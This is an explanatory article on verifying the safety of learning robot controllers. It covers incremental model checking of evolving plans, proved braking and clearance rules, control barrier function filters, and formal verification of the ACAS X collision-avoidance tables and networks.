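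The rules start to apply on 20 January 2027, as the Northern Ireland Assembly confirmed in August 2026 after the latest amendment. That amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed how the Machinery Regulation relates to the AI Act. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, so manufacturers should not need a second assessment under that Act.

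The European Commission must instead write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial online guide, gives 2 August 2028 as the date by which they should apply. Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. Outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions could therefore begin about a year and a half before the detailed AI requirements apply.

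Aviation has its own safety law. According to the guide, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and the 2026 amendment made only a technical correction to this duty.

European Union machinery law defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates or increases a risk requiring certain new protective measures. Learning after approval seems to fall outside this definition if the manufacturer planned it. The assessment before sale would then have to cover whatever the machine may later learn to do. An assessor could at least obtain the full list of gaits for a robot that chooses among 13,000 stored ones. No such list exists for a network that can change all its weights in service, so the assessor would need either a proof that covers every permitted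 change or a separate safeguard that works whatever the network learns.

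## Rover plans that evolve and are checked again

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon proved that robots with simple plans can change those plans in certain ways while in service and still obey rules verified beforehand. She also devised quick checks for other changes. Gordon, then at the US Naval Research Laboratory, later published as Diana Spears.

Gordon started from three conflicting requirements. Designers cannot foresee every circumstance a robot will meet, so it must be able to change its plan. Learning makes its behaviour harder to predict, so someone must verify the changed plan. But verification is slow, and a robot in trouble may need an answer quickly.

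One of Gordon's examples shows how a sensible local change can do harm elsewhere. In 1991 New York's electric utilities were short of power, and the telephone company AT&T tried to help by connecting its own generators to the local grid. This overloaded the local supply and cut off AT&T's power. Its regional network failed, then the national one, and the failure spread to air traffic control and stopped flights across the country. People made that change, but Gordon expected software to make more and more changes of this kind.

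The title refers to Asimov's First Law. Gordon considered the law too general to program directly and replaced it with specific rules that a computer can test, such as "Never delete a user's file".

### From evolution to service

Each robot's plan is a finite-state machine. Each state represents part of the job, such as collecting samples, and allows certain actions. At every time step, each robot takes an action, observes the others' actions, and moves to its next state according to the conditions on the transitions. The plan has no end because the robot keeps responding for as long as it operates.

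A plan goes through these stages:

1. Before launch, an evolutionary method breeds candidate plans from random ones. People can also write the first plan by hand.
2. A model checker, the kind of program that found errors in Remote Agent's executive, verifies the best plan against the rules. If the plan breaks one, someone or something has to repair it.
3. The robot goes into service.
4. When conditions change, the robot alters one part of its plan.
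5. The model checker verifies the altered plan. If it fails, the robot tries a different change or repairs the plan, and the cycle continues.

Learning in service is much more cautious than evolution before launch. The robot keeps a single plan and makes one change to it at a time, which suits surroundings that change gradually.

### A lander, a rover and one bad change

Gordon's main example has a lander and two rovers on another planet. A smaller version with one rover is enough to show the method. Suppose each robot has two states, with one action in each:

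| Robot and state | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Rover, collecting | Collect | Delivering if the lander has just transmitted, otherwise collecting |
| Rover, delivering | Deliver | Collecting |
| Lander, transmitting | Transmit | Receiving |
| Lander, receiving | Receive | Transmitting if the rover has just delivered, otherwise receiving |

The rule is that the rover never delivers while the lander transmits, because the lander would then be taking in new data while sending old data to Earth. In temporal logic this is □¬(deliver ∧ transmit). It concerns what two robots do at the same moment, so the model checker needs a combined machine with a state for every pair:

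| Combined state | Rover | Lander | Next combined state |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT (start) | Collects | Transmits | DR |
| DR | Delivers | Receives | CT |
| CR | Collects | Receives | CR |
| DT | Delivers | Transmits | CR |

From the start, the robots alternate between CT and DR. They never reach DT, the only state that breaks the rule, so the plan passes.

Now suppose dust weakens the lander's antenna and one time step is no longer enough to send its data. The lander learns to keep transmitting for as long as the rover is collecting. This makes sense for the lander alone, but the rover still sets off to deliver as soon as it has seen a transmission. An incremental check, which looks only at what the change could have affected, finds the problem as follows:

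1. The change affects what the lander does after a step in which the rover collects and the lander transmits. Only CT allows that step, and its next state is now DT instead of DR.
2. The original check reached CT, so the new one starts there and follows the altered step. If the original check had never reached CT, the change could not matter.
3. The next state is DT, where the rover delivers while the lander transmits. The checker reports a violation, and the lander has to undo the change or find another.

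The checker does not revisit DR, because any new violation after DR would have to pass through the altered step. Skipping DR saves almost no work when there are only four states. In one set of Gordon's tests, three robots had 45 states each and 12 possible joint actions, so the table for the combined machine had 45³ × 12 = 1,093,500 entries. After a change to one entry in one robot's plan, the computer had to revise at most 45² = 2,025 entries in that table.

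### Changes that need no check

Gordon proved that some changes need no check, whatever the size of the plan. The proofs cover two kinds of rule. A "never" rule forbids a joint action, like the one above. An "eventually" rule requires a response at some point after every trigger, such as a delivery after every transmission.

Deleting a transition is safe for both, even when it cuts the path from the trigger to the response in an "eventually" rule. A plan amounts to a set of endless sequences of actions, and it obeys a rule if every sequence in the set does. Deleting a transition can only remove sequences, so those that remain still obey every rule the original plan obeyed. The same argument works for narrowing the condition on a transition, and for any rule that temporal logic can express.

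The proof also holds for changes that make a plan useless. If the rover and lander delete the step from CT to DR, no endless sequence remains, so the plan satisfies every rule trivially. Gordon therefore required the learning program to check that a change has not made the plan useless, and was still developing a fast way to do this.

When a robot deletes a transition, its plan must still specify what to do when that transition's condition arises. The robot can stay in its current state by moving the condition to a transition that leads back there, but this can break an "eventually" rule. Suppose both robots follow one shared copy of the combined plan and change it so that CT leads back to CT. The rover then collects and the lander transmits forever. They obey the "never" rule, but no transmission is ever followed by a delivery.

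Gordon's results depend on whether the robots share one plan or each change their own:

| Change | "Never" rules, shared plan | "Eventually" rules, shared plan | Either kind of rule, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition, narrow its condition or withdraw an action | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state, or make the robot stay where it is | Safe | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
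| Move a condition to a new transition that leads to a different state | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Add a transition, widen its condition or allow a new action | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A single robot working alone counts as having a shared plan. "Not guaranteed" means that the change may be harmless but needs a check.

In a shared plan, moving a condition to an existing transition is safe for "never" rules because it does not make any new joint action reachable. With separate plans, the same change can make new combinations of states reachable. The lander with the weak antenna only stayed in its transmitting state, but the rover moved on at the same moment, so the pair reached a combination they had never been in before.

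The only changes safe in every column remove options. Such a change is enough when the lander's transmitter breaks, because the lander only has to stop trying to transmit. These changes also need no communication between the robots, because nobody has to rebuild the combined plan. But a robot limited to them could never learn to do anything new. In a later example from Gordon, a rover's radio fails and the lander learns to wait for confirmation from a different rover. That change needs a check because it lets the lander proceed when it previously would not have.

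### Half a billion times faster

Gordon timed the checks on randomly generated plans for three robots, running each comparison 30 times with five rules of the relevant kind. These are the average times for plans of 45 states per robot, including the time to rebuild the combined plan where necessary:

| Change and rule | Full check | Fastest incremental check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One next state altered, separate plans, "never" rules | 0.40 s | 0.002 s | About 230 times |
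| One next state altered, separate plans, "eventually" rules | 0.77 s | 0.09 s | About 8 times |
| One condition widened, shared plan, "never" rules | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | About 100,000 times |
| One condition widened, shared plan, "eventually" rules | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | About 480 million times |

The paper's headline figure, a speed-up of half a billion times, comes from the last row. The incremental check in that row examines only the widened transition, so its running time does not grow with the number of states. If the old condition could have supplied a response that an earlier trigger required, the newly permitted action must be a response too. The new action must also not be a trigger.

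The test also raises many false alarms. Suppose the lander must eventually receive after every delivery, and it widens a transition from "receive" to "receive or pause". The test rejects this change because pausing is not a response, even if the lander always receives on the next step. On the 45-state plans, half of the test's results were false alarms. It never passed a plan that broke a rule, so its errors blocked useful changes without making the robot less safe. Gordon argued that the test is fast enough for a robot to try a long series of changes in less time than a full check takes for one.

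This comparison overstates the test's advantage, though. The full check took 48 minutes because it found every violation, an average of about 12,600 per run, and each one set off a further search. In the second row of the table, where no violations occurred, a full check of "eventually" rules took less than a second. A more general incremental method, which also listed all the violations, took 40 minutes for the task in the last row, and its advantage over the full check was not statistically significant. The speed-up for "never" rules is better evidence that incremental checking works, because the test for those rules gives exactly the same verdicts as a full check.

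### What the proof takes for granted

The proofs cover every action the plan allows, so they hold however a robot uses its sensors to choose among those actions. But they assume that each robot correctly observes what the others did, and that all the robots move from step to step together. Suppose the rover in the small example misses one transmission. It stays in its collecting state while the lander moves on to receiving, which puts the pair in state CR. The rover then waits forever for a transmission and the lander for a delivery, much like the two tasks that stopped Remote Agent. The model checker passed the plan because CR was unreachable in the model.

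Size is another limit. Three robots with 45-state plans have 91,125 possible combinations of states, and a fourth robot raises the number to about 4.1 million. Real plans are much larger than those in the experiments. Fast incremental checks help only after the original plan has passed verification.

Gordon also noted that the method cannot handle plans with probabilities or rules with deadlines, such as a requirement that the lander receive within ten minutes of a delivery. It was designed for one change at a time, and Gordon did not know whether it would be better to check several simultaneous changes one by one or from scratch. The paper does not cover how to repair a plan that fails. Gordon tested the approach on a software version of the rovers and on a board game in which one player evolved its strategy, both much simpler than a robot with noisy sensors.

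Engineers at Honeywell began building on the incremental checks in 2005, and a group at the University of Southern California adapted the work to teams of people and software agents. Spears restated the main results in 2006, but by the 2014 interview with MIRI had come to prefer run-time monitoring because logic-based methods scale poorly. In the interview, Spears recommended a two-level design. At the lower level, robots keep formation by responding to simulated physical forces, so a disturbed formation tends to restore itself. Above them, a monitor provides strict guarantees where the task needs them. Spears considered self-repair, which the 2000 paper had left for later, critical to trustworthy adaptive systems.

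The earlier proofs are still useful. A monitor can stop a robot that is about to break a "never" rule, but no finite observation can show that a robot has broken an "eventually" rule that has no deadline, because the response might still come. A proof about the plan can determine, before the robot acts, whether the plan satisfies such a rule.

### Checking neural networks after an update

Researchers now re-verify changed neural networks in a similar way, though with much smaller savings. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the proof about an old network to check a new one. The underlying verifier tries to prove a bound on the network's output for every input in some range. When its estimate is too rough, it splits the problem into two cases, for example by whether a particular neuron is active, and tries again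 on each. The successful proof is a tree of these cases.

IVAN checks the updated network by starting from the old tree, after removing the splits that helped least. In a small worked example, it needed three estimates, while checking from scratch took nine. On average, it was 3.8 times as fast as checking from scratch on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions and 2.4 times as fast on image classifiers, where the best single case was 43 times as fast.

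Ugare and colleagues explain that re-checking an updated network is harder than re-checking an edited program, because a programmer usually changes a small part of a large program, while most network updates alter weights across one or many layers. Gordon's rovers changed one entry in a table, which left most of the old proof intact. IVAN's proofs are also limited to a network's outputs for a given range of inputs, so they do not by themselves show what a robot will do over a sequence of steps.

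Another approach resembles Gordon's safe changes. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025) computes a region of weights within which every network meets the specification. Training can then use any method and any data, as long as any update that leaves the region is moved back into it. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning, correcting the weights after every training step so that learning a new task cannot undo the safety certified on an old one. These regions allow more than removing options, because the network can learn anything that weights inside the region can represent. If a new task requires weights outside the region, the network cannot learn it fully without a new proof.

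*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes an earlier method with a similar tradeoff. It replaces each weight with an interval and verifies all the networks within those intervals at once. Wider intervals allow larger updates but make the verifier's estimates rougher, so it can prove less.

Repair has advanced too. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, fix trained controllers that fail verification. Their method, ReachECO, works on a special type of network that divides the robot's possible situations into cells and gives the same command throughout each cell. The repair goes as follows:

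1. The program computes, step by step, every situation the robot could reach, rounding outwards so that it misses none.
2. When this set touches an unsafe situation, the program looks for a different command that would avoid it.
3. If no command works, the mistake happened earlier. A car may already be going too fast to brake in time, for instance, so the program goes back a step and looks again.
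4. It changes the commands only in the cells that need it and leaves the rest of the controller exactly as it was.
5. Verification resumes from the earliest step that the repair could have affected.

On a simulated cruise-control task, where a car must not hit the one in front, the program repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. This took about 19 seconds on average when the program was given only the definition of a crash. When it was also given the situations in which a crash is unavoidable, it took two seconds and changed about 8% of the cells. Retraining the same kind of controller until it passed changed about 97% of them. A simulated car-navigation controller had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs but failed verification, and the program made it provably safe by changing 39 cells. Those changes may have removed rare accidents that the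 tests missed, or only situations that the outward rounding had added.

Kresse and colleagues tested only systems described by a few numbers, and they name larger systems as the most important future challenge. They ran the repairs on a server with a graphics processor before the controller went into use. A robot that learns in service would have to carry that computing power or wait to receive a controller repaired elsewhere.

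## Proved safety rules around a learned controller

Engineers can avoid re-checking a network after every update by leaving it unproved and placing a small hand-designed safety filter between it and the motors. If the filter keeps the robot safe whatever the network proposes, the proof doesn't have to cover the network, so the network can be large and keep learning. RoboGuard filtered a language model's plans this way. For a moving robot, the filter's rules also have to cover speeds, distances and brakes.

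### How far to stay from a wall

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved such a rule for wheeled robots. They modelled the physics of the robot's motion together with the decisions of the dynamic window approach, the hand-written planner that Xie and Dames compared with their learned controller. In the model, the robot may always brake, and it may stay still once it has stopped. It may accelerate or take a new curve only if the nearest obstacle is far enough away.

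The distance depends on the robot's speed v, its braking b, its greatest acceleration A and the longest time ε between two decisions. In the worst case, the robot accelerates as hard as it can and cannot reconsider until ε has passed:

1. During that time it travels εv + Aε²/2.
2. Its speed rises to v + Aε.
3. Braking from that speed takes a further (v + Aε)²/2b.
4. Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the clearance the robot needs:

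v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term is the distance needed to brake from the current speed, and the second allows for the delay in reacting. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second, with b = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s² and a decision every 0.1 seconds, the clearance is 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.105, or about 0.41 metres.

This derivation assumes a straight path. The full proof also covers curves and holds for any values of the four symbols. It relies on a condition that every permitted action preserves: the distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than the stopping distance, v²/2b. Braking shortens the distance to the obstacle no faster than it shortens the stopping distance, and staying stopped changes neither. The clearance rule permits acceleration only when the condition will still hold at the next decision. Mitsch and colleagues supplied this condition themselves, and the theorem prover KeYmaera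 carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically.

The proof covers every action the rule permits, so any program may choose among them, including a trained network.

### A valid proof on a wet floor

The proof guarantees safety only if the robot can brake at the assumed rate b. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s². It now needs a clearance of 0.5 + 2 × 0.105, or 0.71 metres. If it still uses the old value of b, it is allowed to accelerate with only 0.41 metres left. A tenth of a second later, it is moving at 1.1 m/s and has 0.30 metres left but needs 0.61 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at almost 0.8 m/s.

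Engineers can instead set b for the most slippery floor they expect, and the robot will then drive as if every floor were that slippery. Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions of the rule with margins for errors in the measured position and speed, and for brakes that deliver only part of the commanded force. Each margin needs a limit on the error, which engineers have to establish by measurement.

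### Obstacles that move

No rule can stop a person from walking into a stationary robot. For moving obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved properties that limit what the robot is responsible for:

| Property | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits an obstacle | They do not move |
| Passive safety | It is never moving when a collision happens | Their top speed is known |
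| Passive friendly safety | It also stops only where others have room to avoid it | Their braking and reaction time are known too |
| Passive orientation safety | Passive safety, except for obstacles outside its field of view, and it can always stop within the area it has observed | Their top speed is known |

Passive safety adds the distance an obstacle could cover while the robot is stopping. The robot in the example takes up to 0.65 seconds to stop, so a person approaching at 1 metre per second raises the required clearance from 0.41 to 1.06 metres. Passive friendly safety also adds the distance the person needs to stop, which is 0.75 metres if they take half a second to react and then slow down at 2 m/s².

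These distances make a robot move slowly in narrow places. Mitsch and colleagues calculated the highest safe speed for a robot that passes through a doorway with 25 centimetres of clearance, accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s², and decides every 0.05 seconds. It can drive at 0.61 m/s if all obstacles are fixed, but only 0.12 m/s if they may move at 1 m/s. Another robot, which has stronger motors and brakes but decides less often, is not allowed through at all when obstacles can move at 2 m/s, so a correct safety rule can also cause the freezing robot problem.

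Part of the caution comes from how the proof measures distance. To simplify the arithmetic, it uses the larger of the distances along two perpendicular axes. For an obstacle on the diagonal, this can require 41% more clearance than the robot needs.

A robot that never moved would satisfy all four properties, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that a safe robot has at least one way to reach a waypoint, and at least one way to cross an intersection as long as the other vehicle keeps moving. With a stricter controller that doesn't let the robot delay unnecessarily, the robot always reaches the waypoint before a deadline, if the deadline allows enough time. Driverless cars have similar distance rules.

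### Learning inside the proved rule

Engineers can check the model's assumptions while the robot runs. A monitor compares the previous and current sensor readings and tests whether the model allows the change between them. Mitsch and colleagues derived their monitor from the verified model by an automatic proof, so it is provably correct too. It detects, for example, an obstacle moving faster than the assumed limit or an acceleration chosen too close to a wall. The robot then takes a fail-safe action such as stopping. This helps less on the wet floor, because the monitor can detect weak brakes only when the robot brakes, and the robot cannot stop well by then.

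Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), used monitors to keep reinforcement learning safe while it is still going on. Their method repeats four steps:

1. One monitor checks whether the last change in the situation fits the model.
2. If it does, a second monitor removes every action that the proved rule forbids, and the learning program chooses from the rest.
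3. If it does not, the learning program may choose any action, including forbidden ones.
4. The program observes the result and updates what it has learned.

Fulton and Platzer proved that the robot never enters an unsafe state during training, provided the world behaves as the model describes. The proof also covers the finished controller if it has a proved fallback.

The third step removes the restrictions when the model turns out to be wrong, because the list of forbidden actions came from that model and a forbidden action may be the one that avoids a crash. In a variant of the method, the program receives a reward for returning to situations the model does describe. Neither version guarantees safety until the model fits again.

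They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the finished controllers from 12,848 starting situations in which a crash was avoidable:

| Outcome | Trained with monitors | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Lost the car in front | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

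The theorem predicts this zero. However, the monitored car fell too far behind the car in front in 96% of cases, so most of its safety came from keeping its distance. Fulton and Platzer write that their method fell behind less often than ordinary learning, but their table shows that it fell behind more often. The rule always permits the car to increase its distance, and the learning algorithm was very basic, so a better algorithm might make better use of the permitted actions.

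They also deliberately made the model inaccurate by having the gap between the cars shrink suddenly with a probability of 5%. The monitored controller then crashed from five starting situations, compared with 10,561 for the ordinary one. When the probability rose to 50%, the monitored controller crashed from 41, and the variant that rewards a return to the model crashed from 34. A partly wrong model can therefore still prevent most crashes, though this is a result from one simulation, not a proof.

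### Switching to a trusted controller

An older design called Simplex replaces the whole controller instead of filtering single actions. The learned controller controls the robot while another program monitors the robot's state. When the robot gets close to the limit of safe operation, that program switches to a simple controller that engineers trust.

The difficulty is choosing when to switch. The trusted controller cannot prevent an accident if it takes over too late, but switching too early means the learned controller is rarely used. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the computer, before each action, simulates that action followed by the trusted controller. If the simulated robot reaches a state where it can stay safely, the real robot takes the action. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over for that step.

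With this method, nobody has to work out in advance which states are safe. But the simulations may have to run too far ahead to finish in time, and they are only as accurate as the model they use. A learned controller trained without regard to safety can also trigger the trusted one so often that the robot performs badly. For instance, each time the trusted controller backs a robot away from a wall, the learned one may drive it toward the wall again.

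### Slowing down as the distance shrinks

A control barrier function imposes a gradual limit instead of a sudden switch. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative where it is unsafe. Every action must then satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts on the safe side stays there. The function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if the robot always has some action that satisfies the condition.

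For a robot driving straight at a wall, h can be the distance d to the wall. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αd. If α is 0.5 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | Highest permitted approach speed |
|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s |

If a learned controller proposes 0.8 metres per second at a distance of one metre, a safety filter based on this condition reduces it to 0.5. The filter leaves a proposal of 0.3 unchanged. In two dimensions, it changes only the part of the velocity that points towards the obstacle, so the robot can still drive past. A single line of arithmetic gives the smallest change that satisfies the condition.

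The choice of α assumes that the robot can brake hard enough to follow the speed limit. A robot that follows the limit exactly has to slow down at a rate of αv. At 1 metre per second, that is 0.5 m/s² with α = 0.5 and 3 m/s² with α = 3, which is more than the wheeled robot in the earlier example could manage even on a dry floor. The simple condition assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, but real motors change speed gradually. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) points out that most mechanical systems need a more complicated form of barrier function.

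### Training with the filter and running without it

Filters can spoil the behaviour of a controller that never trained with them. Kraus and Kuckling's swarm robots, for example, behaved differently under a protective layer that their simulator lacked. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, put the filter into training and then removed it. They argue that noisy sensors and limited computing power make a run-time filter hard to use on a humanoid. At each step of training:

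1. The network proposes an action.
2. The filter corrects the action if it breaks the barrier condition, and the simulated robot carries out the corrected version.
3. The network loses reward according to how badly its proposal broke the condition and how far the proposal was from the correction.

The network therefore learns to propose actions that need no correction. Yang and colleagues first tested this on a simulated point that had to reach a goal among obstacles. These are the success rates over 1,000 random layouts:

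| Training | Running with the filter | Running without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The network trained with the filter but no penalty came to depend on the filter, and without it did worse than a network trained with no safety measures. The penalty seems to account for most of the benefit, since the difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could easily be chance. When random disturbances pushed the point off course, the difference grew, with 91.7% against 87.6%, which is better evidence that filtering during training also helps.

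They then trained networks for the Unitree G1 humanoid. For obstacle avoidance, h was the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle, both treated as cylinders. The real robot located obstacles with a depth camera and avoided them by changing its velocity when the operator's command would have led to a collision. For stairs, h was the distance from the swinging foot to the front of the next step. The robot could not see the stairs and inferred them from the positions and movements of its own body. It climbed steps 30 centimetres high, but caught its feet and stumbled on them when controlled by a network trained without the barrier. Yang and colleagues give no success rates for the real robot, so these runs don't show how reliable it is.

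Without the filter, there is no formal guarantee. The paper's theorem covers filtered motion in a simulator, for a simplified robot that moves at exactly the velocity it receives. Even there it allows a small error, which disappears only as the simulator's time step shrinks towards zero. The evidence for the unfiltered network's safety comes from tests, and in the point simulation removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Keeping the filter is safer where the robot's sensors and computer can support it, and a network trained this way should need fewer corrections.

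Engineers can keep a guarantee when a network replaces a hand-designed controller. Schoellig and colleagues describe networks trained to imitate model predictive control. If engineers can limit how much the network's output differs from the original controller's, they can tighten the original controller's constraints to leave room for the error.

### Robots that fall if they stop

All the wheeled-robot rules use stopping as the fallback, because a robot on wheels is stable when it stands still. A humanoid that freezes in mid-stride falls over, so its safety rule has to keep it within a control-invariant set. This is a set of states where the robot always has some action that leads to another state in the set. In mid-stride, that action might be a quick step to one side.

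The states in which the robot stands balanced form one such set, but a small one. A planner that has to end every short plan at a standstill makes the robot slow. Lunardi and colleagues explain that larger sets for robots are generally too hard to compute exactly, so researchers train neural networks to approximate them. If the approximation is not exactly control-invariant, the guarantee no longer holds.

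Even if engineers deliberately make the learned set small so that it contains only safe states, the robot may be unable to stay in it. Suppose the set for a wheeled robot wrongly leaves out all speeds between 0.3 and 0.7 metres per second. A robot braking from 1 metre per second has to pass through those speeds, so it leaves the set. Engineers can try to verify a learned set, but with one common approach the computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

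Lunardi and colleagues instead use a weaker requirement, allowing the robot to leave the set as long as it can return within a limited number of steps. They prove that certain forms of model predictive control will then always find another plan. If the learned set lacks this property but lies inside a suitable control-invariant set, the robot can still abandon its task safely when planning fails. In simulation, a six-jointed arm broke its constraints less often than under earlier methods and followed its path about as well. The researchers expect the weaker sets to be easier to compute and certify but have not tested this thoroughly. The guarantees also depend on an accurate model and on the learned set having the required property.

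An arm can hold still, so these experiments don't solve the humanoid's problem. One of the methods for learning safe sets requires a motor for every way the robot can move, which rules out walking robots because no motor acts directly on the position of the body. A walking robot also changes its contacts with every step, and Zhang and colleagues note that engineers may need a different barrier function for each kind of contact.

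### Guarantees from camera images

A filter also depends on perception. If the sensors miss a glass door, the filter computes the distance to the wall behind it and lets the robot drive on. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, tried to include this kind of error in the guarantee. Their system works directly from camera images:

1. One network compresses the recent images into a short list of numbers, and a second predicts how those numbers will change after an action. A third scores whether they represent a forbidden situation.
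2. The researchers measure the prediction errors on recordings that they kept out of training, and sort them by size.
3. They choose a bound large enough to cover the required share of these errors, a method called conformal prediction. The forbidden-situation score gets a safety margin in a similar way.
4. Model predictive control looks for a plan that stays out of forbidden situations for every error within the bound.

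Suppose the plan has ten steps and the designers accept a 10% risk that an error exceeds its bound at some point. They can then allow each step a 1% risk. With 999 recorded errors, the bound is the 990th smallest. With only 50, the method gives no finite bound, because 50 errors are too few to set a limit that is exceeded at most 1% of the time. Reducing the total risk to 0.1% would take at least 9,999 recordings.

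The guarantee assumes that errors in use are exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that the two are statistically indistinguishable. To make this plausible, Nath and colleagues recorded runs with random starting points and goals, and kept the plans within the range of situations that the recordings covered. The assumption could still fail under new lighting, or if the planner regularly chooses actions that were rare in the recordings. The third network learned from labelled images what is forbidden, so the guarantee does not cover any hazard that nobody labelled. In tests that included moving objects and handling a rope, the system was safer and reached its goals more often than earlier methods.

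Exchangeability is a poor assumption for a drone in changing wind, so Pan and colleagues give recent errors more weight. Their drone uses a network that estimates the wind's force and retrains twice a second during flight. The program recalculates the estimate's likely error ten times a second, and a barrier filter uses the estimate and its likely error to correct the controls a hundred times a second. The filter keeps the drone further from obstacles while the estimate is poor and lets it fly closer as the estimate improves. A filter with a fixed worst-case limit on the wind would keep the drone at a wide distance throughout.

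In the physical test, a 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability. It assumes limits on how abruptly the flight path and the forces on the drone can change, which a sharp enough gust would exceed.

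## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a neural network

With a safety filter, engineers don't have to prove anything about the network. They can also try to prove properties of the network itself, though critics of learned control often consider this impossible. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions and advises which way to turn. Research versions use neural networks small enough for a program to check their outputs over whole ranges of inputs.

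### Advice from a table

Large passenger aircraft must carry TCAS, a collision avoidance system that dates from the late 1970s and bases its advice on the geometry of the aircraft's paths. The US Federal Aviation Administration later began a complete redesign called ACAS X. The version for crewed aircraft gives vertical advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", while ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, gives horizontal advice.

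Engineers built a Markov decision process instead of writing this advice as rules. The process models how likely two aircraft are to climb, descend or turn after each kind of advice. Engineers gave a near collision a high penalty and an unnecessary warning a lower one, and a computer calculated which advice had the lowest expected penalty in each situation. This produced a large table of scores. In flight, the system looks up the nearest entries and interpolates between them.

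ACAS X is therefore neither clearly learned nor clearly hand-designed. People wrote the model, but an optimisation produces the decisions, and nobody can judge those decisions by reading millions of scores.

### Checking 649 billion situations

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined the table for crewed aircraft during its development. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. No system can always prevent this, because the aircraft may already be too close when the warning comes. The researchers therefore worked in three steps:

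1. For each kind of advice, they derived a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advice avoids a near collision.
2. They proved in KeYmaera, the theorem prover also used for the wheeled robots, that the safe regions are correct.
3. A computer compared the table's advice with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 grid points.

The proof assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. It also assumes that the pilot's own aircraft changes only its vertical speed, and that the pilot follows the advice promptly and firmly enough.

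With a reaction time of three seconds, the computer found about 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, where the table's advice could lead to a near collision and different advice would have been safe. The other 97.7% include points where no advice could prevent a near collision.

In a second comparison, where the pilot was assumed to react at once, the share of such points was similar, at 2.4%. In one of them, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second, so they meet after about 22 seconds. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's aircraft climbs at the same rate. If both continue, they pass about 1,000 feet apart. If the pilot follows the table's advice, "do not climb", the pilot's aircraft rises another 155 feet while levelling off and the intruder descends 1,111 feet, so they pass only 66 feet apart. Jeannin and colleagues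 traced the error mainly to the table's poor estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers then began to improve.

Many of the points found in the two comparisons are less alarming than this one. The proof assumes that the pilot follows the first advice forever, but the real system can issue new advice every second and would often correct itself.

The comparison also left out everything between the grid points. Suppose three kinds of advice have costs of 0, 10 and 4 at one point, and 10, 0 and 4 at the next. Halfway between them the costs are 5, 5 and 4, so the system gives the third kind, which was best at neither point. Jeannin and colleagues were working on a method for these gaps, and suggested a safety filter that would replace any advice outside the safe regions. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022)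 later extended the proofs by modelling encounters as games.

### From two gigabytes to three megabytes

The ACAS Xu table takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a problem for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce its scores. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype with 45 networks that together need less than three megabytes.

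Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

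Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a bad answer between the tested inputs.

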